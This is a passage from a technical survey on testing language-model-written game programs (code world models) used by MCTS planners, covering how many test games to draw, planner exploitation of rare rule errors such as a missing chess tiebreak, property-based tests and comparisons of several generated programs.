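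Some errors stay hidden no matter how many games are played. In one version of the task with sticky patches, an object that would enter a patch stops outside it, so no run records a position inside. Nineteen of 20 programs from the larger of two GPT-5.4 models passed both their own test and a new one without describing the patch correctly. These errors are harmless because a planner that simulates moves from a real position never gets inside the patch either.

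### Which trajectories to collect

Testers usually use random games because they are quick to generate and need no skilled player. If every legal move has some chance of being played, every reachable state has some chance of being reached, but that chance can be tiny. For example, if only one of two moves is safe at each of 16 steps, a random game gets through all 16 once in 65,536 attempts on average.

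Expert games reach such positions easily. The expert is usually a planner that uses the reference implementation, so it plans with the true rules. But its games contain few blunders, and MCTS simulates many bad moves during its search. A program could mishandle those moves and still match every expert game. A planner that always makes the same choices may also repeat one game, in which case 100 recordings test no more than one would.

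A test can cover both expert and random play by mixing the two kinds of game, but each bound is then looser than if all N test games were of that kind. If each game is an expert game with probability m and a random game otherwise, a pass shows with confidence 1 − d that the share of expert games that touch an error is at most ln(1/d) / (mN). For random games, the bound is ln(1/d) / ((1 − m)N). With an even split, 600 games give a bound of about 1% for each kind at 95% confidence.

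Even one expert game can reveal mistakes that random games miss. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon, in which one careless move ends play, and a program that was wrong only in the final round. The program made no mistakes on 2,000 random games. When one of those games was replaced with a game played by a planner that had the true rules, the test found four mistakes. Aguilar Martín designed Beacon to produce this result, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

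The tester can also look for rare events directly. At a rarity of 0.0253, about one in 40 random games from the reference implementation includes the tiebreak, so finding ten examples takes around 400 games and no calls to the language model. A failure on a hand-picked game is as conclusive as any other failure, but a pass does not count toward N because hand-picked games are not a random sample of play.

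Chan and Cotterell choose test cases on which candidate programs disagree. Their method has a language model write many candidates, weights them by plausibility, and asks for the true output on the input expected to narrow them down most. If one tic-tac-toe program counts the diagonal (2,4,6) as a win and another doesn't, the true output for a board with that diagonal complete shows which program is wrong. On CodeARC, a benchmark for reconstructing Python functions from examples, the method raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model that chose its own inputs, with up to 10.5 fewer examples.

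This approach can miss rare rules. It picks its questions from a random sample of inputs, so if the sample doesn't cover a rule, the questions won't either. And if every candidate omits the same rule, the candidates never disagree about it.

*VisualPatchWorld* (2026) describes a similar method for simulated physical tasks. The method draws 200 short action sequences, runs the five on which the candidate programs disagree most, and keeps the program that comes closest to the real outcome. In 9 of 24 comparisons, it chose the same program as picking the one with the lowest error on recorded data. Most of the worse choices were in one task, Cube. Five unusual cases can reveal a difference between programs, but they are weak evidence of which program is best overall.

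### Selecting transitions in Mind-Studio

Selection can also help earlier, when the language model writes the program. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-Studio*, had language models write programs for four Atari games. Most recorded transitions show ordinary movement, which would fill the prompt without revealing many rules. The system therefore scores each transition by what changes in it:

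- An object that moves adds 1 + 0.3 × its horizontal distance + 0.5 × its vertical distance.
- An object that appears or disappears adds 10.
- Each change in how objects relate, such as a new contact, adds 4.
- An explicit game event adds 10.

Dong and colleagues score each transition with a weighted count of its changes, which they call an entropy score although it involves no probabilities. A step of four pixels to the right scores 2.2. Picking up a key could score 24 or more, because the key disappears, a contact changes and the game registers an event. The system puts the transitions with the highest scores in the prompt, plus some extra ones for coverage. In Montezuma's Revenge, it also makes sure to include rare interactions such as climbing a rope.

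For that game, they compared selected transitions with data from random play. The table shows how often the program predicted the player's exact position one step later, as a share of 988 transitions from a random session.

| Model that wrote the program | Selected transitions | Random-play data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 46.2% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.3% | 11.9% |

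Selection gave better results for two of the three models. The comparison covers only one game. The two sets of data came from different play sessions, so the difference may not be due entirely to the scoring. None of the programs was close to accurate enough to pass an acceptance test.

The score is used to choose material for the prompt but is not used in the test. This is sensible, since a test made up of high-scoring transitions would not measure a program's accuracy in ordinary play.

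### Setting N

1. Choose the largest acceptable share of games that touch an error, ε, and the confidence, 1 − d. The starting point is N = ln(1/d) / ε, which is 300 games for 1% at 95% confidence.
2. Allow for repeated attempts. If up to k versions of the program may take the test, replace d with d/k. For five versions, N rises from 300 to 461.
3. Run a few thousand random games on the reference implementation and count how many games each written rule affects. To see all of R rules with confidence 1 − d, ln(R/d) divided by the lowest rarity is enough. Use this number if it is larger than the one from step 2.
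4. Treat very rare rules separately. A rule that affects none of 3,000 games has a rarity of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence, and could need 3,000 games or many more to show up. Collect or construct reachable situations in which it applies, and keep them as an extra test that does not count toward N.
5. If the test mixes random and expert games, divide the number from step 2 by the share of the smaller group. With an even split, 461 becomes 922. The random games alone should still reach the number from step 3.
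6. Finish the program before drawing the test games, and draw a completely new set of N games after every repair.

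## Testing the situations that the planner reaches

A planner chooses its moves, so its games differ from games played with random moves. In the five-by-five chess game, Aguilar Martín found that 43% of games between two MCTS planners reached the limit of 100 moves, compared with 3% of random games. A program can therefore pass a test on random games and still be wrong about endings that planners often reach.

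### Why a planner runs into errors

MCTS gives more simulations to actions with high scores. If the program wrongly scores an action as a win, the search keeps returning to it and usually picks it. Suppose a position has 20 legal moves, none of them wins, and the program has an independent 1% chance of mistaking each one for a win. A random player picks a misjudged move 1% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the 20 looks like a win is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%, and a planner that finds one will play it. In model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model of its task and uses it to choose actions, this problem is known as model exploitation.

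Other errors cause the planner to miss threats. If the tic-tac-toe program lacks the diagonal (2,4,6), the planner doesn't particularly favor moves on that diagonal, but an opponent who knows the rules can use it to win. MCTS doesn't account for this threat, because it simulates the opponent with the same faulty program. Games against a random opponent understate the harm, because such an opponent completes the diagonal only by luck.

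### What the theory guarantees

Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the basic case for planning with a learned model. If the model is accurate enough, the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best in the model performs almost as well in the real task as the best policy for that task. The simulation lemma bounds the difference.

Take a task with at most H steps and a score between 0 and 1. Suppose that in every state, and for every action, the model's outcome departs from the true one with probability at most ε. A run in the model then departs from the real run with probability at most Hε, so any policy's expected score in the model is within Hε of its real score. Let π* be the best policy in the real task and π̂ the best policy in the model. Moving π* from the real task to the model lowers its score by at most Hε. In the model, π̂ does at least as well as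 π*. Moving π̂ back to the real task costs at most another Hε. Therefore

real score of π̂ ≥ real score of π* − 2Hε

The words "in every state" are the difficulty. A deterministic program with even one wrong transition has ε = 1, which makes the bound useless. The same argument gives a version that suits programs better. Let p(π) be the probability that a game played with policy π meets at least one error. Then the real score of π̂ falls short of the best possible by at most

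p(π*) + p(π̂)

This bound depends on how often errors come up in the best play and in the play that looks best according to the program, not in random play. MCTS only approximates these two policies, but the bound still suggests testing the program on games played by a planner with the true rules and on games played by a planner with the generated program.

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem. Researchers train a model to predict well and then use it to earn rewards, but better predictions don't necessarily lead to better control. Murphy's overview gives the example of an image-predicting model with limited capacity, which can reduce its average error more by getting the background right than by tracking a small moving object, even if only the object matters for control. *A Unified View on Solving Objective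 Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that later research has found that a model's accuracy is often not correlated with how good the resulting actions are.

One response is to train the model and the policy together with a single objective, as in *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021). The policy then learns to avoid states where the model's predictions are unrealistic. Standard MCTS with a generated program has no such safeguard.

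An experiment in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) shows how much a planner's score can depend on its model. The planner tried every sequence of three actions in its model, then acted in the real environment for 12 steps. With a verified program as its model, it scored 7.5, the same as with the true environment. A simple heuristic with no model scored 5.0, and random actions scored 3.8. When a language model predicted the next states instead, the planner scored 0.0. That comparison is not quite even, because cost limited the planner to two steps of lookahead when it used the language model, and the software treated unreadable replies as predictions of no change.

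### What an error rate of 0.07% means

The backgammon programs of Lehrach and colleagues failed about 0.07% of the held-out tests. If each step of a simulation went wrong independently at that rate, a 60-step simulation would have about a 4% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.9993⁶⁰). With 1,000 simulations per move, about 40 would be affected. If these were spread evenly over the legal moves, they would shift all the scores by similar small amounts and rarely change the planner's choice.

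Independence is the weak assumption here, because a program's errors cluster in the situations that its wrong lines handle. This clustering can't raise the average share of affected simulations above 60 × 0.07% = 4.2%, but it may leave most positions unaffected while nearly all simulations from a few positions run into the error. In those few positions, every score the planner compares could be wrong.

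Even the 4.2% ceiling holds only if the simulations contain the same mix of situations as the test. If the planner steers toward situations where the program is wrong, their share can be much higher.

### When random tests were enough

Aguilar Martín first looked for harmful errors in small games with complete rules, and found almost none. Two language models wrote 30 programs for generalized tic-tac-toe, Trike and the chess game without the tiebreak, and 23 of them passed the test on 40 random games. Aguilar Martín then compared each of those 23 with the true game in the states that a planner using that program visited over 20 games. Agreement in those states was at most 0.8 percentage points lower than in random play.

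To see why, Aguilar Martín invented six extra rules and measured how many random games each rule decides and how much worse a planner plays if it ignores the rule.

| Game | Extra rule | Random games it decides | Effect on play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Whoever fills the last square wins | 0% | None |
| Connect Four | Four in a row at a corner loses | 3% | Weak |
| Connect Four | Filling the top center square wins | 12% | Strong |
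| Connect Four | Three in a vertical row in the center wins | 23% | Strong |
| Connect Four | A two-by-two square wins | 38% | Strong |
| Five-by-five chess | An infantry breakthrough wins | 75% | Strong |

All the rules with a strong effect were also common in random play. The rarest of them came up in 12% of random games, so the chance that 40 such games would all miss it is only 0.6%. Six rules are a small sample, but they suggest that a gap is harmful only in the unusual case where planners often trigger a rule that random players seldom trigger.

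### The missing tiebreak

The chess game meets those conditions because planned games last longer. The piece-count tiebreak at the 100-move limit decides only 2.5% of random games. Aguilar Martín says it decides about half of games under competent play, but in the same study only 27.5% of 120 games between planners reached the move limit, and the tiebreak can't decide a game that ends earlier. The rule therefore probably decides fewer than half of planned games, though planners still reach the limit far more often than random players do.

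The main experiment isolated the effect of this rule. One planner used the true rules, and the other used a hand-written copy of the game without the tiebreak. Both ran 600 simulations per move. Over 2,400 games, with draws counted as half a win, the planner without the tiebreak scored 0.404 (95% confidence interval 0.384 to 0.424). When both sides had the true rules, the score over another 2,400 games was 0.495 (0.475 to 0.515). Leaving out the tiebreak therefore lowered the score by 0.091.

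Aguilar Martín ran the games in 20 batches with different random seeds, and the loss in play per batch ranged from 0 to 0.19. Treating each batch as a single observation gives a wider interval for the loss in play, from 0.065 to 0.117, which still excludes zero.

Without the tiebreak, the program scores a game that reaches the 100-move limit as a draw even when one side has more pieces. A planner therefore has no reason to win back a piece before the limit when it is behind, or to prolong the game until then when it is ahead.

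Leaving out the tiebreak barely lowers accuracy when it is averaged over states. Programs without the tiebreak agreed with the true game in at least 98% of the states that their own planner visited, and in every sampled state that a planner with the true rules visited. Fewer than 1% of visited states are at the limit with unequal numbers of pieces, partly because two equally strong planners tend to finish with equal numbers. Tests using games between such planners may therefore miss the error completely.

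In the second experiment, described earlier, GPT-5.4 mini wrote 20 programs from rules without the tiebreak. As a control, it also wrote 20 from the complete rules. Planners using the programs that passed then played under the true rules.

| Rules in the prompt | Programs that passed | Score | Play cost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tiebreak | 9 of 20 | 0.345 | 0.154 (0.135 to 0.173) |
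| Complete | 20 of 20 | 0.471 | 0.024 (0.000 to 0.047) |

All nine programs lost, with play costs between 0.11 and 0.19. In ten of the other eleven runs, the tiebreak decided at least one of the 40 recorded games, and the program could not match that result. The eleventh program failed because of errors in the basic game. So the test caught the missing tiebreak rule whenever the tiebreak decided a recorded game.

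The programs generated from incomplete rules lost 0.154 in play, clearly more than the 0.091 lost with the hand-written version. Aguilar Martín suggests that generated programs contain other imperfections. These may explain part of the difference, but the programs written from complete rules lost only 0.024. The prompt should state the tiebreak rule, since the models did not add it when given recorded examples of the tiebreak.

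### Expected harm

The play cost and the probability of a miss combine into a simple formula. If a program lacks a rule of rarity r, and a test on N random games decides whether a planner may use it, then

expected harm = play cost × (1 − r)^N

Aguilar Martín calculated this for the same range of move limits as before.

| Move limit | Rarity | Harm, 20 test games | Harm, 40 test games | Harm, 80 test games |
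|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33.7% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 60 | 10.7% | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 80 | 5.6% | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| 120 | 1.1% | 0.096 | 0.076 | 0.048 |
| 140 | 0.7% | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.070 |

Harm is close to zero when the rule is common, because the test rejects the program. As the rule gets rarer, harm rises toward the full play cost. The table uses a rounded play cost of 0.12. The more precise estimate of 0.091 would make every figure about a quarter lower.

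The table also assumes that the play cost stays the same when the move limit changes, and some evidence supports this. At limits of 30, 60 and 100 moves, planners reached the limit in 18%, 24% and 28% of games, with no clear trend given the sample size. For random players, the share fell from 44% to 13% and then 7%. A direct measurement at a limit of 30 gave a play cost of 0.112. There is no such support for the two longest limits, where the calculated harm is greatest.

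The formula gives an expected value before the test is run. Once a program that lacks the rule has passed, the test has missed the error, and planners that use the program incur the full loss in play.

Aguilar Martín also proves that the play cost can't exceed the probability that the planner's search runs the program in the faulty region at some point in a game. Suppose two planners use the same random numbers against the same opponent, one with the generated program and one with the true code. They make identical moves until the generated program returns a wrong result. Games without a wrong result therefore end the same way, and in the remaining games the scores differ by at most 1.

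This limit is often too loose to be informative, because MCTS visits so many positions. In the chess variant, a random continuation from the start ends in a decisive tiebreak about 2.5% of the time. With 600 simulations for the first move, at least one almost certainly ends that way, so the limit is close to 1, while the measured loss was 0.091.

### Matches between planners

Matches measure the effect on play directly, but how informative they are depends on the opponent. Lehrach and colleagues ran 200 matches per game between the planner with the generated program and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and another 200 between that planner and MCTS with the true code. The results below are the planner's wins, losses and draws.

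| Game | Against Gemini | Wins by forfeit | Against MCTS with the true code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5–0–195 | 0 | 0–0–200 |
| Connect Four | 200–0–0 | 3 | 97–103–0 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 182–17–1 | 0 | 125–75–0 |
| Generalized chess | 200–0–0 | 189 | 67–60–73 |
| Backgammon | 200–0–0 | 200 | 15–185–0 |

Of the 787 wins against Gemini, 392 were forfeits. Co-author Carter Wendelken explained in a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026) that the researchers allowed no retries after an invalid move. As in gin rummy, wins by forfeit provide little evidence about the generated programs.

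The matches against MCTS with the true code are better evidence. Murphy (2026), in *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*, calls this opponent "cheating" because it has the real rules. If the generated program is correct and the planners are otherwise equal, neither side should have an advantage once both have moved first equally often. The results for Connect Four and generalized chess fit this. Generalized tic-tac-toe is a less clean comparison because the planner with the generated program also had a value function (code that estimates how good a position is) and its opponent did not.

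In backgammon, the planner with the generated program won 8% of its matches when it went first and 7% when it went second. These results don't fit Lehrach and colleagues' claim that the two agents are "similarly good" and that neither clearly wins in any of the games. In the abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference, they repeat that their method beats or matches Gemini in nine of ten games, which is a different comparison.

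The cause of the losses is unknown. Errors spread evenly at a rate of 0.07% would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result, so either the errors matter much more in planned play than that rate suggests, or something else in the setup was responsible. The researchers generated five programs per game and picked one at random for each match, so results for each program would help to distinguish these explanations. If programs with perfect held-out scores lost as often as the rest, the known errors could not be the main cause.

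The same backgammon planner won 98% of its matches against random play. The program would have looked excellent if the planner had faced only Gemini and a random player.

### Tests for planned play, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to add games played by planners to the acceptance test. Some should come from planners with the true rules, some from planners with the generated program, and some from matches between the two, which are more likely to produce uneven positions. When Aguilar Martín added competently played games to the chess recordings, about two transitions involved the tiebreak, and accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.9996. The program was rejected because the test required a perfect score, but a pass mark of 0.999 would have accepted it.

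Planned games take much more computing time than random ones. At 600 simulations per move and an average of 52 moves, one game needs about 31,000 simulations, each of which takes at most about as long as a random game. Calls to language models cost little by comparison, about $2 for all of Aguilar Martín's experiments.

Random games still belong in the test, but passing only those games gives a weak guarantee for other kinds of play. If a game lasts d moves with at most b legal moves each time, another player could encounter an error up to b^d times as often as a random player does. With three legal moves per turn and eight turns, that factor is 6,561.

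When a test set mixes random and planned play, its guarantee for planned play depends on how many planned games it contains. If each player in the held-out games of Lehrach and colleagues was equally likely to be a random player or a planner, only about 25 of the 100 games were between two planners. A perfect score on 25 such games would show, with 95% confidence, that at most about 12% of games between two planners encounter an error.

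A more thorough test runs the planner with the generated program and checks every answer the program gives during a simulation against the reference implementation. If N fresh games produce no mismatch, then by the bound from the previous section, the share of games with a wrong answer is at most ln(1/d)/N, with confidence 1 − d. By Aguilar Martín's upper limit, the play cost against the same opponent is no higher than that share. For 300 games at 95% confidence, the play cost is at most 0.01.

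In the chess variant, such a test would almost certainly have found the missing tiebreak during the first move. But every simulated step has to run twice, and someone has to translate between the two programs' ways of storing a state. A mismatch also doesn't show how much the error matters, since the search may have reached it through moves that no sensible player would choose.

Another option is to search for disagreements on purpose. *AdverMCTS* (2026) does this for ordinary programming problems. One tree search writes programs, and a second writes tests and is rewarded for those that expose a disagreement. For a game, the second search could look for sequences of legal moves after which the generated program and the true code differ.

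Aguilar Martín tried a simpler version that follows the game tree to its deepest states first and stops at the first difference. It found the planted error in Beacon after 17 states, but nearly every wrong move there ends the game, so there was only one long branch to follow. In most games the number of branches grows exponentially with depth, so the search can run out of time. If it has found no difference by then, that doesn't rule out differences in the states it didn't reach.

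Of these tests, only direct matches against a planner with the true code measure how much a planner's average score drops when it uses the model-written code instead. Both planners need the same number of simulations and should take turns going first, so that two identical planners would each score 0.5 on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of c at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 2/c² games, or roughly 240 games for a drop of 0.091 and 3,500 for a drop of 0.024. Frequent draws would reduce these numbers.

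Shorter matches can give misleading estimates. Aguilar Martín's estimate of the play cost was 0.117 after three batches and 0.131 after five, before it settled at 0.091 after twenty. The result also applies only to the planner settings and the opponent in the test. A stronger opponent might exploit the same error more often, so a program needs new matches when the planner changes.

Comparing transitions first makes sense because it takes less computation than playing matches and shows where an error is. Matches are most useful afterward, to check whether the program plays as well as it should or whether a known error is harmless enough to leave alone.

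### When there is no reference implementation

Sometimes people can play the real task but have no trusted code for it. The planner can then play the real task, using the generated program to search, while a tester compares each real transition with the program's prediction. This checks the states that planned play reaches, but only for the actions the players took, so the thousands of other continuations in each search remain unchecked.

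Comparing several generated programs fills part of that gap. A planner searches with one program while the tester runs the others on the same inputs and investigates every disagreement. The tester can settle some disagreements with a short experiment in the real task and others by consulting the written rules. The programs should come from separate runs, preferably of different language models, so that they are less likely to share mistakes.

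Lehrach and colleagues used a tournament for a similar purpose in their games with hidden information. They generated five programs and built a planner on each. Because the planners could not use the true game, they played inside one of the generated programs, called the host. Two hosts and all pairings of the five planners gave 50 match-ups of 50 matches each. If a match crashed or a planner made an illegal move, both sides lost. The researchers then rejected every program whose planner scored more than 10% of the payoff range below the best planner.

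A tournament like this removes programs that crash or play badly under the host's rules. It can't correct the host's mistakes, and may even favor a planner whose program shares them. It also can't reveal an omission that all the programs share, such as the tiebreak missing from the nine chess programs that passed. Without the real task or trusted code, the written rules are the only independent standard.

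## Checking the program against the written rules

Checks based on the written rules can cover situations that no recorded game contains. They need neither recorded play nor a reference implementation.

### From a rulebook to tests

1. Split the rules into numbered statements, each short enough to test separately.
2. For each rule, write an example where it applies and a counterexample where it almost applies but doesn't.
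3. List the invariants, and the symmetries and other general properties that follow from the rules.
4. Link each rule to the lines of code that carry it out, to find missing rules and unexplained code.
5. Run the examples, and test the properties on many generated states.

The first three steps should come before anyone reads the program. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) kept the code from their test writers because a tester who sees a bug in the code tends to treat it as intended.

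For Connect Four, with rows and columns numbered from 0 and row 0 at the bottom, the result could look like this:

| Rule | Code | Example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The board has seven columns and six rows and starts empty | `initial_state` | All 42 squares are empty | Column 7 does not exist |
| 2. Players take turns | `apply_action` | Player 1 moves after player 0 | Player 0 does not move twice in a row |
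| 3. A disc falls to the lowest empty square of a column that isn't full | `legal_actions`, `apply_action` | The first disc in column 3 lands in row 0 | Column 3 is not a legal move after six discs |
| 4. Four discs in a row, in any direction, win | `winner` | Row 0, columns 0 to 3 | Three discs, a gap and a fourth disc |
| 5. A full board without a winner is a draw | `returns` | The last disc completes no line | The last disc completes a line, so its owner wins |

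### Properties and a planted error

Unlike an example, which tests one case, a property-based test states something that should hold in many cases, and a computer generates the cases. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) explain that such a test needs a property, a generator of valid inputs, and an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the output is right. They had language models write such tests for ten large programs, including databases and compilers. The programs' maintainers confirmed 65 of the 136 bug reports that did not duplicate earlier ones.

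In every Connect Four position, player 0 has as many discs as player 1 or one more, no disc lies above an empty square, and at most one player has four in a row. A computer can play thousands of random games inside the generated program and check these invariants after every move.

Other properties compare two states. A move should add one disc and leave the other squares unchanged. If both players mirror all their moves, so that column 0 becomes column 6, the board should be mirrored and the result should stay the same.

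Now suppose the program contains this code:

```python
LINES = ([[(r, c + i) for i in range(4)] for r in range(5) for c in range(4)]
         + [[(r + i, c) for i in range(4)] for r in range(3) for c in range(7)]
         + [[(r + i, c + i) for i in range(4)] for r in range(3) for c in range(4)]
         + [[(r + i, c - i) for i in range(4)] for r in range(3) for c in range(3, 7)])

def winner(board):                       # board[row][column] is 0, 1 or None
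    for line in LINES:
        discs = {board[r][c] for r, c in line}
        if discs == {0} or discs == {1}:
            return discs.pop()
    return None
```

The first line should have `range(6)` instead of `range(5)`. The error leaves out the four horizontal lines in the top row, so the program includes only 65 of the 69 winning lines.

Random games rarely end on one of the missing lines. All four lines include the top center square, and in Aguilar Martín's experiment with invented rules, a rule that awarded a win for filling that square decided only 12% of random games. A top-row win also needs three neighboring columns to be full and all four top discs to belong to one player, with no earlier win. If one random game in 1,000 ended this way, a test of 40 games would miss the error 96% of the time.

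A property test can build the lines directly. This one uses Hypothesis, a Python library:

```python
@given(r=st.integers(0, 5), c=st.integers(0, 6), player=st.integers(0, 1),
       step=st.sampled_from([(0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, -1)]))
def test_rule_4(r, c, player, step):
    line = [(r + i * step[0], c + i * step[1]) for i in range(4)]
    assume(all(0 <= y <= 5 and 0 <= x <= 6 for y, x in line))   # on the board
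    board = [[None] * 7 for _ in range(6)]
    for y, x in line:
        board[y][x] = player
    assert winner(board) == player
```

If the test picks lines uniformly at random, 100 picks have a (65/69)¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.3%, of missing all four faulty lines. There are only 69 lines and two players, so a loop over all 138 cases would certainly find the error. Either test has to compute the lines independently, because a test that took them from the program's `LINES` would pass despite the error.

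The discs on these test boards float in the air, and a program only has to be right in reachable states. A failure therefore needs confirmation from a legal game. In this one, the players choose the columns

4 4 4 4 4 2 2 2 2 2 2 3 3 3 3 3 3 6 5 5 5 5 5 0 5 0 4

and player 0 wins on move 27 with columns 2 to 5 of the top row. The faulty program lets the game continue.

The other tests would probably miss this error. The example for rule 4 uses the bottom row. The invariants fail only if the game continues past a top-row win and the other player then also completes four in a row, which is even rarer than the win itself. The mirror test passes because the missing lines are mirror images of one another. It would catch an error that affected only one of the two diagonal directions.

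### How well rule-based tests work

Haeri and Ghelichi measured how much the written rules help. They had two Claude models write short Python functions from brief descriptions that left out some requirements. Of the 48 functions, 30 had bugs. The larger model then wrote all the tests, given different information in each condition.

| What the tester received | Buggy functions caught |
|---|---|
| The brief description | 0 of 30 |
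| The description, with twice as many tests | 3 of 30 |
| The description, with an instruction to test edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| The full rules in one paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The full rules as a numbered list, with one test per rule | 30 of 30 |

Most of the benefit came from having the rules, and numbering them added a little. Property tests written from the brief description caught 28 bugs, but 2 of the 15 sets of tests rejected a correct program. Both counted the Roman numeral "IIII" as an error, although no rule made it one.

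The experiment probably overstates the benefit for code world models. The testers had rules that the programmers never saw, but a model that writes a game program usually gets the whole rulebook. On eight algorithmic tasks with clear requirements, the researchers found no bugs in 45 valid programs, so the tests had nothing to catch.

One test per rule can also miss an input that the program handles wrongly. To test the rule that a size must be at least 1, a tester tried 0, which the program correctly rejected, but the program wrongly accepted −1.

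Reading the code helps find inputs that break the written rules. In *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), one agent derived invariants from the written requirements of 25 applications, and only then read the code to look for inputs that might break them. A second agent worked from the code alone. A language model reviewed the failed tests and counted 169 distinct bugs. Both agents found 70 of these, only the first found 56, and only the second found 43. The researchers checked a sample of 25 by hand and agreed that all were bugs.

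In a chat application, both agents noticed that two pieces of code had conflicting rules about whether a member could remove another of equal rank. The requirements allowed it, but the agent without the requirements proposed changing the code that was already correct. Game programs can have the same problem if, for example, `legal_actions` and `apply_action` each check whether a column is full.

Properties written by a language model need checking too. According to the survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), Vikram and colleagues found that such properties were often wrong, or trivial in the way that checking only a function's return type is trivial. Planting errors in a correct program is a good way to find weak tests. For example, the tests are too weak if they all still pass after someone removes a group of winning lines from the program.

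### Checks in OpenWorld

OpenWorld is an open-source framework in which a language model writes a world's transition function from rules in plain language. According to *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, OpenWorld accepts a program if it has the required function and keeps the declared invariants in trial runs. A second language model can also criticize the program. The paper reports that these checks raised accuracy by 0.24 over accepting programs without checking them, where accuracy is the share of chosen test cases (probes) in which the program matches a hand-written correct one.

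A program could pass the checks without following its rules. With a weak model of three billion parameters, OpenWorld accepted every program, but none handled all the branches of the rules correctly. In a related test with a model of that size, repairs raised the share of accepted programs from 62% to 100%, but the accepted programs got only 65% of the probes right, compared with 62% without repairs. Each condition had only eight attempts.

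One of the test worlds simulates a software team. Shipping a feature adds one unit of technical debt and then creates one new bug for every four units of debt. If a program divided the debt by five instead, an example in which shipping a feature brings the debt to four units would reveal the error. An invariant against negative counts would not catch it, because dividing by five never makes a count negative.

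Many of the paper's authors also develop OpenWorld. The 0.24 gain may not hold for current models, which are far stronger than the small ones in these tests, but the limits of invariants don't depend on the model.

### Language models and people as reviewers

A language model can review a program by comparing it with the rules, but just rereading its own work is unreliable. When Haeri and Ghelichi let a small model revise its own functions without tests, it broke three correct ones and fixed none. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) calls this a "cycle of self-deception", in which a model repeats its own mistakes. To avoid this, the paper uses one model to write general properties and turn them into tests, and sends the simplest failing case to the model that writes the code.

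A critic should supply the number of the rule, a sequence of legal moves, and the result that the rule requires. A computer can run the moves, and a person can check the expected result against one sentence of the rules. A verdict alone can't be tested this way, and it can depend on irrelevant details. In one OpenWorld experiment, a model that chose among candidate bug fixes made the same choice in only 28% of rounds when the researchers reversed the order of the candidates.

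People are good at noticing that a rule has no code, or that a function does something no rule mentions, but they are worse at spotting small slips. Someone checking rule 4 would see code for horizontal lines and could easily accept `range(5)`, especially since the `range(4)` next to it is correct. Reading is also slow, and Shukla and colleagues see it as the bottleneck now that agents write code so quickly. A list of rules and properties is much shorter than the program, so a person should check it first and then read the code for the rules that matter most or are hardest to test.

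### Several programs from the same rules

Testers can also look for disagreements between several generated programs, as described earlier. In the OpenWorld experiments, comparing each of 30 programs with the majority answer caught every error and raised no false alarms. This method misses an error if all the programs misread the same rule in the same way.

Programs written by the same model are likely to share misreadings because the same training data and habits shape how the model interprets a sentence each time. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured shared failures across twelve models and 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. On average, 66% of pairs of faulty programs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than independent programs would, and 72% did so on edge cases.

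Groups of three programs also voted on each answer. Groups from a single model achieved 27% of the reliability gain that voting would have produced if failures had been independent, and groups from different models achieved 44%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Most of the models were small or from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

Studies disagree on whether stronger models make more independent errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. The second study used benchmark questions and résumé ratings instead of code, which may explain the difference.

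*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-launch program, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. This time, coding agents wrote the programs, and 48 of them passed a first test of 200 cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

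Most of the shared failures came from a single mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle contains them if they form a wide, flat triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake in three programming languages.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But more than half of the single-program average came from one program with 10,469 failures, which the other two programs in a group could outvote. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their programs had the same mistake.

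Comparing programs is therefore a good way to find one-off mistakes like the `range(5)` in Connect Four. But agreement between programs is weak evidence that they implement an unclear rule correctly, even if different models wrote them.

### Valid programs that model the wrong situation

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, tested whether a program that runs correctly also describes the right task. Their benchmark has 44 scenarios: ten toy cases for testing the evaluation itself, nine simple games, eleven practical situations such as dividing scarce resources, and fourteen situations involving cultural norms. Five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, produced 410 world models for the last three groups.

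For the games, 134 of 135 generated models passed a strict mechanical audit, which checks, for example, that probabilities add up to 1 and that every action leads to a defined state. Only 28 had exactly the same structure as the researchers' reference model, and the average structural F1 score was 0.366.

The F1 score combines two numbers. Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces, and precision is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference also has. The formula is

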